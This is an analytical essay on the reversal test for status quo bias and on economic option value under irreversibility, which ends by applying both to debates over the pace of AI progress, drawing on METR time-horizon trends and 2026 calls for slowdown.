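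Bostrom and Ord quoted an article by the social scientist Kean Birch as an example of scepticism about enhancement, and Birch replied in *Neoliberalising Bioethics* (2008). He argues that an increase and a decrease can be bad for entirely different reasons. Enhancing some people's intelligence might threaten equality, while damaging their intelligence would be unjust. He accuses Bostrom and Ord of treating the two changes as alike merely because both have bad results.

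However, the test does not depend on that assumption. At any local optimum, moving up and moving down are both harmful, usually for different reasons, just as too much salt spoils a soup in a different way from too little. Someone who defends the present value has to explain why the two harms balance at exactly that point. Equality can sometimes explain it, as it does for people of average means, but Birch would have to show that his two reasons balance at today's level of intelligence.

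Birch has a better point when he says that the present is constantly changing, whereas Bostrom and Ord treat it as a fixed position on a scale. If average intelligence is already rising because of better schooling, "no change" could mean keeping it where it is or letting it go on rising. One solution is to make the rate of change the parameter and consider whether it should be higher or lower. The test then works as before, provided everyone agrees which quantity they are discussing.

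Hofmann (2019), in *Progress bias versus status quo bias in the ethics of emerging science*, suspects that ethicists have exaggerated the influence of status quo bias. He argues that it is at best one of many influences on attitudes to new technology, and that progress bias, his term for unjustified optimism about science, may be just as strong. If status quo bias does matter less than people think, rejecting changes in both directions is weaker evidence of it. Hofmann proposes a corresponding test for progress bias, which the reversal test cannot detect.

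### Reasons to keep what already exists

Nebel (2015), in *Status Quo Bias, Rationality, and Conservatism about Value*, argues that preferring something because it is the status quo can be fully rational. He begins with the Coca-Cola Company's decision in 1985 to replace its drink with a sweeter one that had done much better in blind taste tests. Customers were angry to lose the old drink, and the company eventually brought it back. Nebel doubts that Coca-Cola itself is a good example, since he doesn't think the original drink is valuable for its own sake. He uses "status quo bias" for any preference for something because it is the status quo, while Bostrom and Ord reserve the term for unjustified ones. In their terms, he argues that some preferences that look like status quo bias are not.

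He does not think that being the status quo is in itself a reason to keep something. In his example, a genie offers to switch British traffic to the right-hand side of the road overnight, replacing the signs and giving drivers vivid memories of always having driven on the right. Many people would see no reason to prefer the left merely because Britain drives on the left now.

Nebel finds a deeper reason in the work of the political philosopher G. A. Cohen. Cohen held that people have reason to preserve valuable things that exist, even when they could replace them with things of equal or greater value. It would be wrong to destroy a great painting to make room for a slightly better one. In the Bible, God lets Job's children die and later gives him ten more. The new children may be just as good as the old ones, but Job still has reason to wish he had kept his first children. In Cohen's view,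 someone who treats a valuable thing as exchangeable cares about its value and not about the thing itself.

Cohen's principle gives people a reason to reject both directions. Raising or lowering intelligence might damage existing ways of life, and that would be a loss even if what replaced them was equally good. This reason applies to whatever level of intelligence a society has, so they don't have to explain a coincidence. Suppose that a small increase in a parameter improves things by 3 units but disturbs existing things whose preservation is worth 5. The increase makes things worse on balance, as a decrease would, so the present level is a local optimum. If the increase improved things by 8 units, preserving what exists would not be reason enough to refuse it. Nebel therefore describes Cohen's principle as only a partial rescue, since the reasons for enhancing intelligence may outweigh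 it.

The principle is also weakest against small changes, where the reversal test is strongest. A one-point rise in average intelligence would hardly destroy anyone's way of life. A defender can say that many small steps add up to a large loss, but then needs to explain why people should refuse the early steps instead of taking them and stopping later.

Cohen thought Bostrom and Ord's method did not apply to his view, because they discuss only consequences and he was not telling people to bring about the best ones. Nebel disagrees, because he thinks acting rightly can itself make an outcome better. In his example, two strangers are drowning, and a man could save them by taking a lifebuoy from his mother, who would then drown. Fewer people die if he takes it, but Nebel finds it plausible that the world is better overall if he doesn't, because he has then acted rightly. Similarly, one good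 feature of leaving things as they are could be that people have rightly preserved something valuable. Anyone who thinks that only the effects of an act can make it right will reject this reasoning.

Nebel warns that people can use the principle as an excuse. The principle gives no reason to preserve injustice or harm, but many arrangements contain both good and bad. Cohen's example was ancient Egypt, which had both pyramids and slavery. Nebel thinks ending injustice usually matters more than preserving what is valuable, even when people are right to regret the loss.

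It is harder to see how Cohen's principle could justify keeping a rate of change. Nebel interprets "things" broadly enough to include practices and traditions, and some practices do depend on a certain pace, such as a craft that each generation learns from the last. But people do not usually cherish a speed for its own sake. Faster change may destroy more of what they value, but if the present rate is already destroying valuable things, that is a reason to go slower than the present rate. Someone who accepts this conclusion passes the reversal test because they want slower change, but someone who wants to keep the present rate still has to explain why slowing down would be bad. *Wisdom of the Established Pattern* likewise praises a natural caution that favours slow change over rapid change, which is no reason to keep whatever speed a society has reached.

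Nebel offers a second, more tentative argument that would apply to a rate. The philosopher Larry Temkin has questioned whether "better than" is transitive, that is, whether A must be better than C if A is better than B and B is better than C. Two years of terrible torture seem better than four years of slightly milder torture, which seem better than eight years of something milder still. If this series goes on long enough, it ends with an extremely long life containing one extra mosquito bite a month. Hardly anyone thinks that life is worse than the two years of torture, but it must be if these comparisons are right and "better than" is transitive.

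If Temkin is right, there may be no consistent ranking of the options, and people need another way to choose. Nebel suggests that they compare each option with the status quo and take the one that improves on it most. The present rate of some change can serve equally well as the point of comparison. But this method favours keeping the present rate only if every alternative is worse, and people who believe that must still explain why, as the reversal test requires.

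### People who cannot rank the options

A person may also keep things as they are without thinking that either change would be bad. Suppose someone does not know whether raising or lowering a parameter would be better. If higher is better, raising it would gain 10 units and lowering it would lose 10. If lower is better, the results are reversed. They have too little evidence to settle on one probability that higher is better, and they regard anything from 30% to 70% as reasonable.

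| Probability that higher is better | Expected result of raising | Expected result of lowering |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | −4 | +4 |
| 50% | 0 | 0 |
| 70% | +4 | −4 |

Each change is better than staying put at some reasonable probabilities and worse at others. The economist Truman Bewley proposed that people in this position keep the status quo unless they find an alternative that is better at every probability they consider reasonable. He called this the inertia assumption. The person in the example therefore stays put. One of the two changes would be an improvement at any probability except exactly 50%, but they don't know which one.

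The options are incomparable for this person, which is different from being equally good. Someone who found two jobs equally good would take whichever paid a pound more, but someone who cannot compare life as a doctor with life as a musician may remain undecided even after the doctor's salary rises slightly.

Following the inertia assumption can also prevent a foolish sequence of choices. Suppose a doctor cannot rank her job against a musician's, and cannot rank the musician's job against a doctor's job with slightly lower pay. If she changes jobs whenever she doesn't think the new one is worse, she may become a musician and then a doctor again on lower pay, which is definitely worse than where she began. If she moves only when she thinks the new job is at least as good, she keeps her original job and avoids the loss. Nebel reports that the economist Michael Mandler interprets status quo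 bias in a similar way. On Mandler's account, people who cannot rank all their options can follow such a policy without missing outcomes they would definitely have preferred. This justifies the policy by its good effects and does not require the status quo to have any value of its own.

The reversal test does not apply to a person who consistently withholds judgement about whether a change would have good or bad consequences, because the test begins with the judgement that changes in both directions would have bad ones. For the same reason, they cannot use their uncertainty to argue that a change would be bad. If somebody else has evidence that it would be good, the uncertain person has no argument against it.

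Few critics of enhancement can honestly take this position, since nearly all of them are sure that lowering intelligence would be bad. They could say that lower values are definitely worse and that nobody can tell about higher ones. But it would be surprising if people's ability to judge stopped at exactly the present value, and this needs an explanation, just as a local optimum does. In some cases there is a good one. For example, people have seen what brain damage does, but no society has had a much higher average intelligence than today's. This explanation does not work for a parameter that has been both higher and lower in the past, or that varies between countries.

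Someone who is clueless has no idea what the long-term effects of a change would be, but the long-term effects of leaving things alone are just as hard to foresee. If cluelessness were a reason not to act, it would equally be a reason not to leave things alone. The inertia assumption avoids this problem by giving the status quo a special role, but it does not determine what the status quo is. Before a clueless person can apply the assumption when the poison arrives in Bostrom and Ord's story, they have to decide whether keeping the status quo means taking the therapy or doing nothing.

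## When does waiting keep options open?

The inertia assumption applies to people who cannot rank their options and may never be able to. Someone who expects to know more soon has a different reason to keep things as they are: an irreversible choice today would prevent them from using what they learn later. Economists have worked out how strong this reason is and when it fails.

### Wilderness and factories

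The idea comes from two 1974 papers in environmental economics, Arrow and Fisher's *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* and a paper by Claude Henry. In the simplest version, someone must decide whether to preserve or develop a tract of land. Development is permanent. Nobody yet knows how much people will value the wilderness or the development in the future, but everyone will know by the next period.

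Analysts used to handle such cases by replacing each uncertain benefit with its average and picking the plan with the highest total. Fisher (1997), in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics*, admits that he did this too. The method leaves out the option to find out what a wilderness is worth before deciding what to do with it, which is lost once the land becomes a car park.

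Let *W* be the future benefit of keeping the wilderness and *D* the future benefit of developing it. An owner who will know both before choosing can expect the average of whichever turns out larger, written E[max(*W*, *D*)]. An owner who has to settle the matter in advance gets only the larger of the two averages. The difference is the option value:

option value = E[max(*W*, *D*)] − max(E[*W*], E[*D*]).

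Suppose the wilderness will be worth either 0 or 100, with equal probability, and the development will be worth 60. An owner who decides in advance develops the land and gets 60. An owner who waits to learn what the wilderness is worth gets 100 half the time and 60 the other half, an average of 80, so the option value is 20. Option value can't be negative, because someone who knows the facts can still make the choice they would have made without them.

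Arrow and Fisher called this quantity quasi-option value because other economists were already using "option value" for something that depends on people's dislike of risk. Quasi-option value doesn't depend on that dislike, so a person who cares only about average outcomes has the same reason to wait.

*Investment Under Uncertainty* (Dixit and Pindyck, 1994) applies similar reasoning to firms. Suppose a firm can build a factory, at a cost it can't recover, but doesn't know whether the price of its product will rise or fall next year. Its opportunity to build resembles a call option, which is the right, but not the duty, to buy a share at a fixed price. Building uses up the option. An expected profit is therefore not enough to justify building now, because the firm might expect a larger profit if it waited. *Irreversibility, Uncertainty, and Cyclical Investment* (Bernanke, 1980) puts the rule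 in terms of information. A firm should invest only when deferring the project would cost more than the information it would gain is worth.

Fisher shows that the environmental and financial theories have the same mathematical form. He points out that the option to postpone has value only because people learn while they wait, and that what they learn has value only because they can still postpone.

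### Three conditions and an example

Waiting keeps a valuable option open if three conditions hold:

1. Acting now would be irreversible.
2. Useful information arrives during the wait.
3. The choice is still available afterwards.

Suppose an irreversible act gains 100 with probability 0.6 and loses 100 with probability 0.4. Acting now has an expected value of 60 − 40 = 20. Waiting one period multiplies the value of what follows by 0.9, because the benefits come later.

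If people are certain to learn during the wait how acting would turn out, they will go ahead only in the good case, so waiting is worth 0.9 × 0.6 × 100 = 54. If they learn nothing, they will go ahead anyway, and waiting is worth 0.9 × 20 = 18, slightly less than acting at once. Learning therefore adds 36 to the value of waiting.

The 36 that learning adds is the expected loss people avoid, a 40% chance of losing 100, multiplied by 0.9 for the delay. A larger possible gain would not increase the 36, but it would increase the value lost to delay. If the good outcome were worth 700, acting now would be worth 420 − 40 = 380 and waiting with full learning would be worth 0.9 × 420 = 378. Learning would still add 36, but delay would subtract 38, so people should act now even though they could find out everything by waiting.

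Economists use "option value" both for the value of learning to somebody who waits and for the net advantage of waiting over acting now. Traeger (2014), in *On option values in environmental and resource economics*, explains how the two are related. In the original example, the value of learning is 36, but the net advantage is 54 − 20 = 34, because waiting without learning is worth 2 less than acting now. With a possible gain of 700, the value of learning is still 36 but the net advantage is −2, so an argument for waiting has to show that the net advantage is positive.

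**Irreversibility** is a matter of degree. Suppose that people who act now and get the bad outcome can undo it at a total cost of *c*. Acting now is then worth 60 − 0.4*c*. If *c* is below 15, this is more than 54, the value of waiting, so they should act now even though they would learn everything by waiting. *The Odd Notion of “Reversible Investment”* similarly concludes that uncertainty does not affect when a firm should invest if the firm can reverse the investment.

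**Information.** People often have only some chance of learning what they need to know. If that chance is *p*, waiting is worth 18 + 36*p*:

| Chance of learning the outcome | Value of waiting | Better choice |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 18 | Act now |
| 5.6% | 20 | Equal |
| 20% | 25.2 | Wait |
| 50% | 36 | Wait |
| 100% | 54 | Wait |

The information must also be good enough to change a decision. Suppose that people get a forecast by waiting. If the forecast is right 80% of the time, they should follow it, and waiting is worth 36. If it is right only 60% of the time, the act is as likely to succeed as to fail even after a pessimistic forecast. People then have no reason to change their plan, so waiting is worth 18, the same as if they had learned nothing. Research can teach people a great deal about a subject and still have no option value for a particular decision.

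**Availability.** The opportunity may lapse, or a rival may take it. With a 20% chance of learning, waiting is worth 25.2 if the opportunity is sure to remain. If it disappears with probability *q*, waiting is worth 25.2 × (1 − *q*), which falls below 20 once *q* exceeds about 21%. With full learning, that threshold rises to 63%.

People can often wait more than once. If each period brings a new 20% chance of learning the answer and the choice never disappears, waiting until they learn it is worth about 38.6. But they should still accept at most about a 21% risk of losing the choice in each period, because at that level of risk they gain nothing by waiting even once.

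*Pilot Early, Commit Late* (Tewari, 2026), which models when firms should adopt AI, repeats a warning from management research that a series of decisions is not automatically an option. The holder of an option must have a credible right to act later, a limited loss if they don't act, and a real decision to make when the time comes. Putting off a choice therefore doesn't keep it open if somebody else will make it in the meantime.

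### When waiting is irreversible too

Land that nobody builds on this year can still be built on next year. But some pollutants stay in the environment for decades, so every year of waiting to cut emissions adds to them. On the other hand, a policy to cut emissions commits society to costs, such as scrubbers for power stations, that it cannot recover if the pollutant turns out to be harmless.

*Fundamental irreversibilities in stock externalities* (Kolstad, 1996) studies the tension between emitting less today to avoid permanent damage and investing less in pollution control to avoid wasting money on equipment. *Irreversibilities and the Timing of Environmental Policy* (Pindyck, 1998) calls the damage that early action prevents a "sunk benefit", the counterpart of a sunk cost.

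One has to calculate which consideration is stronger. *Optimal Timing Problems in Environmental Economics* (Pindyck, 2001) gives an example in which a policy costing $2 billion would end emissions of 300,000 tons of a pollutant a year. Each ton in the environment does $20 of damage a year. In ten years, this figure will change permanently to either $10 or $30, with equal probability. The discount rate is 4%, and 2% of the pollutant decays each year. In an ordinary cost-benefit analysis, the policy's benefits are worth $2.5 billion, which favors adopting it today.

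The alternative is to wait ten years and adopt the policy only if the damage turns out to be $30. Waiting saves $1.330 billion, because society pays later and has only a 50% chance of paying at all. It also causes $1.243 billion of extra damage. Of this, $0.824 billion comes from emissions during the ten years and $0.419 billion from later emissions in the case where society never adopts the policy. On net, waiting is better by $0.087 billion.

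Pindyck then changes the assumptions:

| Yearly decay of the pollutant | Future damage per ton | Saved by waiting | Extra damage from waiting | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | $10 or $30 | $1.330 billion | $1.243 billion | Wait |
| 1% | $10 or $30 | $1.330 billion | $1.492 billion | Act now |
| 2% | $0 or $40 | $1.330 billion | $0.824 billion | Wait |
| 1% | $0 or $40 | $1.330 billion | $0.989 billion | Wait |

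Changing the decay rate by one percentage point is enough to reverse the answer. Greater uncertainty about the damage favours waiting here, even though the chance of $40 might seem a reason to hurry. If the damage is high, society still adopts the policy after ten years. The gain from waiting comes from avoiding an expense that society would regret if the damage is low.

In Pindyck's 1998 model, society can adopt a policy to cut emissions at any time, while the damage per ton keeps fluctuating. Uncertainty multiplies the level of damage at which society should act by γ/(γ − 1). If the damage has no trend, γ = ½ + √(¼ + 2*r*/σ²), where *r* is the discount rate and σ measures how much the damage fluctuates in a year. At a discount rate of 4%, fluctuations of 10% raise the level by about 42%, and fluctuations of 20% double it. Pindyck explains that adopting the policy commits society to lower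 emissions permanently, while a short delay commits it only to a little more pollution. But he assumes that society can never recover any of the policy's costs, which he concedes may be extreme.

Other climate models differ on how the prospect of learning should affect present policy. *Global Warming, Irreversibility and Learning* (Ulph and Ulph, 1997) examined the common claim that people should cut emissions more today if they expect to learn more about the damage. It showed that even the simplest model of global warming fails the standard mathematical conditions that would guarantee this. In an earlier version, Ulph and Ulph put numbers into such a model and found that, for most of the values they tried, the prospect of learning was a reason to cut emissions less. *Learning and stock effects in environmental regulation*, another climate model from the 1990s, suggests a compromise in the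 form of a temporary carbon tax, which may be better than a permanent one because it may leave society more flexible.

Narain, Hanemann and Fisher (2002), in *Uncertainty, Learning, and the Irreversibility Effect*, defend the original result that the prospect of learning favours delaying an irreversible investment. Arrow, Fisher and Henry had proved this for cases where the choice is all or nothing or where benefits rise in proportion to the amount invested. Later economists concluded that the result often fails in more complicated cases. Narain and colleagues reply that these economists had found conditions that guarantee the result, and that it can still hold without them. They regard the actual exceptions as special cases. Their defence doesn't settle what to do about climate change, because society still has to weigh the irreversible investment against the irreversible pollution.

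Anyone who cites a possible catastrophe as a reason for waiting has to show that waiting makes it less likely. *Uncertainty in Environmental Economics* (Pindyck, 2006) describes a model in which a disaster may permanently reduce everybody's welfare to zero. Society should pollute less if the probability of the disaster rises steeply with pollution. But if the probability is the same whatever people do, the risk is a reason to pollute more, because restraint would not delay the disaster. After reviewing the research up to 2006, Pindyck concluded that economists understood the theory well but could not yet say whether to act quickly or slowly on global warming.

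Even a small amount of irreversible harm from waiting can make acting now the better choice. In the earlier example, with a 20% chance of learning, waiting is worth 5.2 more than acting now. If waiting caused permanent damage worth 6, acting now would be better.

### When people learn only by trying

In the cases so far, information arrives whatever anyone does. *Rationally Biased Learning* (De Lara, 2017) studies a case where it depends on what someone does. A hunter returning to camp sees the grass moving and suspects a snake. He can cross the grass or make a long detour, and he finds out whether there was a snake only if he crosses. He faces this choice repeatedly.

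Suppose the detour has a value of −10 to him, a bite −100 (the snake is not deadly), and a safe crossing 0. If he knew the probability of a snake, he would cross whenever it was below 10%, because at 10% crossing and the detour have the same expected value. But he has to estimate the probability from his own crossings. Each crossing is therefore worth more to him than its immediate result, because it also improves his estimate. The best strategy is to calculate the Gittins index of crossing, which includes the value of what he might learn, and to keep crossing while the index is higher than the value of the detour.

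De Lara proves that a hunter who follows this strategy changes his behaviour at most once. When he takes the detour he learns nothing new, so his estimate stays the same and he takes the detour every time he sees the grass move from then on. A hunter who starts out pessimistic enough never crosses, while one who starts by crossing stops only if he is bitten.

De Lara also proves that when crossing is worthwhile, a hunter who gives it up always overestimates the danger. If the true probability of a bite is 5%, he might be bitten several times early on by bad luck, raise his estimate to 25% and stop crossing, so he never discovers his mistake. A hunter who underestimates the danger keeps crossing and corrects his estimate from experience.

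De Lara presents this as a rational basis for status quo bias. The hunter is not biased under Bostrom and Ord's definition, because he has good reasons for each decision. But he cannot say he is taking the detour only until he knows more, because the detour prevents him from learning more. De Lara suggests that many countries may have ended an experiment in the same way when they decided to give up nuclear power after the 2011 accident in Japan.

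The result depends on the hunter being alone in an unchanging world. If his neighbours cross the grass and tell him what happened, he learns even if he takes the detour. If somebody invents a thick boot, a bite would do less harm and he should reconsider his route. So whether people learn anything by waiting depends partly on what others do in the meantime.

When people can learn only by trying, a small trial may be better than either waiting or full commitment. In the numerical example, waiting without learning is worth 18 and acting now is worth 20. A trial that reveals the outcome but lowers the payoff by 5 is worth 54 − 5 = 49, and people should prefer it to acting now as long as the reduction is less than 34. The trial must be reversible or small enough for people to survive its failure. Similarly, in Tewari's model, a pilot project is better for a firm than waiting exactly when the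 ability it builds is worth more than the project costs.

A trial may also require change in either direction. Pindyck's 2006 survey describes work by Kelly and Kolstad showing that the ability to learn can justify higher emissions now, because scientists can learn more about the effects of greenhouse gases when concentrations are higher. Van Wijnbergen and Willems (2012), in *Optimal Learning on Climate Change*, argue that the value of learning gives even climate sceptics a reason to reduce emissions. People who want to learn by trying therefore still have to decide which trial they would learn more from and which would do less damage if it went wrong.

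### The number of options and their value

"Keeping options open" suggests that more options are better. This is true if one choice leaves people with every option the other would, plus some more. The owner of a wilderness can still build anything a developer could have built, or leave it wild. If people give up nothing to keep the extra options, someone who chooses well can't be worse off for having them.

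Counting options doesn't work when waiting and acting each close an option that the other leaves open. A society that delays cutting emissions keeps its money but loses the chance of a cleaner atmosphere, while one that acts now keeps that chance but spends the money. To choose between them, a society has to compare what the options are worth.

Many options are worth nothing because nobody would ever choose them. In the numerical example, waiting with full learning is worth 54, and adding a hundred options that lose money would leave it at 54. But adding one option that pays 80 when the original act would fail would raise the value of waiting to 82.8. People would then get 100 with probability 0.6 and 80 with probability 0.4, and 0.9 × (60 + 32) = 82.8. Pindyck makes a related point about pollution. If benefits and costs are proportional to emissions, being unable to remove past emissions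 should affect present policy only if people might later want to remove them.

*The Irreversibility Effect Revisited* shows that the prospect of better information favours the more flexible choice if information is worth more to people who have more flexibility. That condition holds for the wilderness, because only an owner who has not yet built can use what they learn. It would not hold if the extra flexibility consisted of options that no discovery could make attractive.

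An irreversible act can also create options. A child who learns to read can't go back to being illiterate, but she has far more options than before. Suppose that people who act in the first period and succeed can carry out a second project worth 70 in the next period, and that people who wait cannot. Acting now is then worth 20 + 0.9 × 0.6 × 70 = 57.8, which is more than the 54 from waiting with full learning. Counting only the options that an act destroys therefore leads people to wait too often.

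### When option value answers the reversal test

Option value can explain why somebody rejects a change in either direction. Suppose that raising a parameter would gain 100 with probability 0.6 and lose 100 with probability 0.4, and that lowering it would have the opposite effect. Both changes are permanent, people can make only one, and they will know next period which is better. Raising the parameter now is worth 20 and lowering it is worth −20. With a discount factor of 0.9, waiting is worth 0.9 × 100 = 90, because people can then choose the change that gains 100.

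They should therefore leave the parameter alone for now, even though they are certain its present value is wrong. If losing a better opportunity counts as a harm, this meets Clarke's version of the burden of proof, which requires a reason to expect that trying to change the parameter will do harm, but it doesn't show that the parameter is at a local optimum.

But this explanation requires both changes to be irreversible, and for many parameters each change can undo the other. A council that raises a speed limit in spring can lower it again in autumn. If it can do so easily, option value is no reason to oppose either change.

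Often only one direction of change is irreversible. A country can cut down an ancient forest in a year but cannot put it back, so option value is a reason to cut down less of it. It is not a reason to oppose protecting more forest, since the country can withdraw the protection later. Someone who opposes both more felling and more protection therefore needs a separate reason to oppose protection, such as the income that loggers would lose.

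The asymmetry may even be a reason against keeping the parameter at its current value. If raising the parameter closes valuable options, lowering it may keep more of them open, and someone who cares about options should then want it lower. They would pass the reversal test as Sandel does, by wanting a change in the opposite direction. To defend the current value as a way to keep options open, they would have to show that lowering the parameter also closes options, and that neither change is worth the options it would close.

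Option value is also a reason for delay whatever the parameter's current value. If average intelligence were 90 or 110 instead of 100, someone who wanted to wait for more evidence before changing it permanently could give the same argument. But the argument stops justifying delay once the chance of learning is too low. In the numerical example, people should act once that chance falls below 5.6% per period. Anyone who relies on the argument should therefore be able to say what they expect to learn, roughly when, and which findings would change their mind.

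Delaying a change is easiest to understand when the parameter is a state, such as the area of a forest. When the parameter is a rate, the world keeps changing even if the rate stays constant. A country that holds its emissions at today's level adds the same amount of pollution every year, and some of that is irreversible. To keep its options open while it learns, the country has to compare what it loses each year at the present rate with what it would lose at a higher or lower one.

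## What happens when the test is applied to the pace of AI progress?

AI progress is a rate, like a country's yearly emissions. Two people can therefore agree that it should stay unchanged and still want very different futures. "Unchanged" can mean:

1. a frozen capability level, so that the best systems get no better than they are today;
2. a constant pace, so that they improve by the same amount every year;
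3. a continued trend, so that they go on improving as they have been, which at present means by a larger amount every year;
4. unchanged policy, so that nobody takes new measures to speed AI up or slow it down, whatever pace results.

### How far the four baselines diverge

The research organisation METR measures AI systems by their time horizon, which is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that a system completes half the time. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, report that time horizons on METR's tasks, most of which involve software, are doubling about every 3.6 months, or growing roughly tenfold a year. The horizon was about an hour in March 2025. The best public models now reach up to 27 hours on METR's newer and harder tasks.

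Starting from 27 hours in November 2026, the four baselines lead to these horizons:

| What stays unchanged | After one year | After two years |
|---|---|---|
| Capability level | 27 hours | 27 hours |
| Pace (the same number of hours added each year) | 51 hours | 76 hours |
| Trend (doubling every 3.6 months) | 270 hours | 2,700 hours |
| Policy | 89 to 2,700 hours | 290 to 270,000 hours |

The second row adds 24.3 hours a year, the amount the horizon gained over the past year if it followed the trend. The range in the last row is only an illustration. The doubling time lengthens to 7 months at the low end and shortens to 1.8 months at the high end.

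A full-time job takes about 2,000 hours a year. After two years at a constant pace, the best systems could do tasks that take a person nearly two weeks. If the trend continued instead, they could do tasks that take a person well over a year.

The difference between a constant pace and a continued trend depends on the unit of measurement. Someone who counts doublings instead of hours will call the trend a constant pace, because the number of doublings per year stays the same. People using either unit would agree on whether a proposal makes progress faster or slower at a given moment, which is all the reversal test requires. But someone who wants the pace to stay the same for several years has to say what they are counting. Researchers usually count doublings, and by that measure the current pace is about tenfold a year.

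If the baseline is the pace of progress under unchanged policy, it is a forecast, and such forecasts have been changing. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) describes an earlier trend in which time horizons doubled about every 7 months between 2019 and 2025, or grew a little over threefold a year. An essay from early 2026, *METR Time Horizons*, put the newer rate at about tenfold a year and predicted that it would fall again in 2026 or 2027, but it had not fallen by November 2026.

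The pace of AI progress may even rise, because AI systems now do part of the research that improves AI. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) reports METR's estimate that the AI company Anthropic is making progress about twice as fast as it used to. METR would not be surprised by any figure from 1.3 to 3 times, and it guesses that AI causes about 80% of the current acceleration. Outsiders cannot check much of this because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026).

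Lifland and colleagues also forecast when a company would rather rely on AIs alone for research than on a team of the best human researchers. They get July or September 2027 by extending the recent pace in a straight line, and February 2027 by using a model in which AI keeps speeding up its own development. The second forecast is earlier partly because the model also assumes today's systems are already better at research.

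Some analysts doubt that time horizons describe AI progress in general. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found acceleration on three measures, but mostly in programming and mathematics, where computers can easily check answers. Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (2026) compared projections based on METR's work with data from inside OpenAI and Google. For tasks that AI completes 80% of the time, the projected horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's figure and 41 times as long as Google's. OpenAI's figure also grew much more slowly between June and October than projected.

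The doubling time seems fairly solid as a description of METR's tasks. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, allowed for uncertainty about how long people need for each task and found that the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. The horizons, however, could be wrong by a factor of 2.3. The baselines diverge even if growth is much slower than METR finds. With the older doubling time of 7 months, a continued trend leads to a horizon about twice as long as a constant pace does after one year, and 4.5 times as long after two.

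Each baseline has its own pair of changes to compare. If the baseline is the current capability level, the two changes are releasing better models and withdrawing models that people already use. For a constant pace, they are adding more or fewer than 24 hours to the horizon each year. For a continued trend, they are shortening or lengthening the doubling time. Unchanged policy has no obvious pair, because policy is not a single quantity. Someone who defends it has to choose a quantity, such as public spending on data centres or the strictness of limits on training, and consider both raising and lowering it.

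### Who has to explain their position?

Anyone who wants AI to advance more slowly passes the simple test, because they think a change in one of the two directions would be an improvement. This side has grown quickly. In July 2026 the AI Futures Project, a non-profit that forecasts AI, published *AI 2040: Plan A*, whose six authors include the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo and his colleague Thomas Larsen. As Axios' *First look* reports, they want the United States and China to agree on a verified slowdown that would delay superintelligence (AI that outperforms the best human experts at virtually everything) until 2040. Larsen called the present course a "really scary status quo", which suggests that he isn't attached to it.

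In September 2026 Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, called for a global slowdown. Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk agreed that a slower pace was needed, according to Isaac's (2026) New York Times report, *Top A.I. Leaders Call for Slowing Down A.I. Development*. In November Lifland and colleagues went further and called for an industry-wide pause or a substantial slowdown, ideally a pause followed by an international agreement.

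*Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement signed by 1,386 employees of leading AI companies, makes a more modest request. It argues that society "may need the option to buy time" and asks the US government to support the tools that a slowdown would require. This is the simplest application of the argument from keeping options open. Having the tools adds an option and by itself removes none, so people can support the request without wanting a slowdown yet or having a view about the best pace.

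Accelerationists, who want AI to advance faster, pass the test just as easily. Semafor reports that they criticised Plan A and dismissed the idea that superintelligence will inevitably destroy humanity. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) argues that people alive today can expect longer lives if superintelligence arrives reasonably soon. He points out that 170,000 people die every day, so a world without superintelligence is not a safe baseline. In many of the cases he considers, he favours getting to the brink of superintelligence quickly and then pausing briefly before deploying it fully, which is not a defence of the present pace as such.

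The two sides disagree less about dates than their names suggest, because they start from different forecasts. Plan A assumes that superintelligence would arrive in 2030 if governments did nothing, so arrival in 2040 would be a ten-year delay. Someone who expected it in 2050 and wanted it in 2040 would be asking for faster progress. Scott Alexander, a blogger who wrote some of the plan's text, says in *Introducing Plan A* (2026) that its supporters imagine their slow world going much faster than accelerationists imagine their fast one. He expects a cure for cancer by 2035 under the plan.

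Which positions need defending depends on whether the parameter is the pace or the capability level:

| Position | Parameter: pace | Parameter: capability level |
|---|---|---|
| Slow down | Passes (wants it lower) | Passes (wants it to rise, but later) |
| Speed up | Passes (wants it higher) | Passes (wants it to rise sooner) |
| Keep the current pace | Must explain | Passes (wants it to rise) |
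| Freeze at today's level | Passes (wants it to be zero) | Must explain, unless they would also welcome a lower level |

Common Dreams' *Urgent Calls to Halt AI Race Grow* (2026) reports on the movement for a halt. The movement's supporters can say they want a lower pace, so they pass in the first column. But if they think that better models would be bad and that withdrawing the present ones would be bad too, they still have to explain why AI should stop at the level it happens to have reached, even if they find it more convenient to apply the test to pace.

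Passing in both columns does not rule out status quo bias either. Someone may want AI to slow down because they are attached to the world as it is and slower AI would disturb it less. One could check for this by applying the test to another parameter, such as how much AI affects people's work. If they object to both a smaller and a larger effect than today's, the burden of proof is again on them to justify keeping the current level.

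None of the people named above says that the present pace is about right, but there are several ways to defend that view. The most natural is to argue that competition has already brought the pace to its best level, as evolution did with the size of the heart. A company that could profit from going faster would do so, and one that was spending too much on speed would cut back.

However, companies balance their own gains and costs. They don't receive all the benefits of faster progress, such as the value of a medical discovery to patients, and they don't bear all the harm. The pace that suits them is best for society only if the benefits and harms they leave out cancel. The employees who signed *Pacing the Frontier* believe that competition discourages every company and country from slowing down alone. Martin, in *Why AI's Biggest Rivals Are Suddenly Calling for Restraint*, likewise thinks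 that competing incentives could make a slowdown unlikely even though the rival chief executives say they want one. An executive can therefore consistently oppose slowing their own company while believing that everyone should slow together. This competitive pressure explains the current pace but gives no reason to think it is the right one.

A defender of the current pace could also say that society has adapted to it, as buildings have been designed to suit people's height. But the rate of doubling has roughly doubled within a few years, so schools, courts and legislatures have had little time to adapt. Suppose someone thought in 2023 that the pace at the time, threefold a year, was about right, and thinks the same of today's tenfold. Unless they can name something that has made faster progress better or safer since then, they probably prefer the current pace because it is current.

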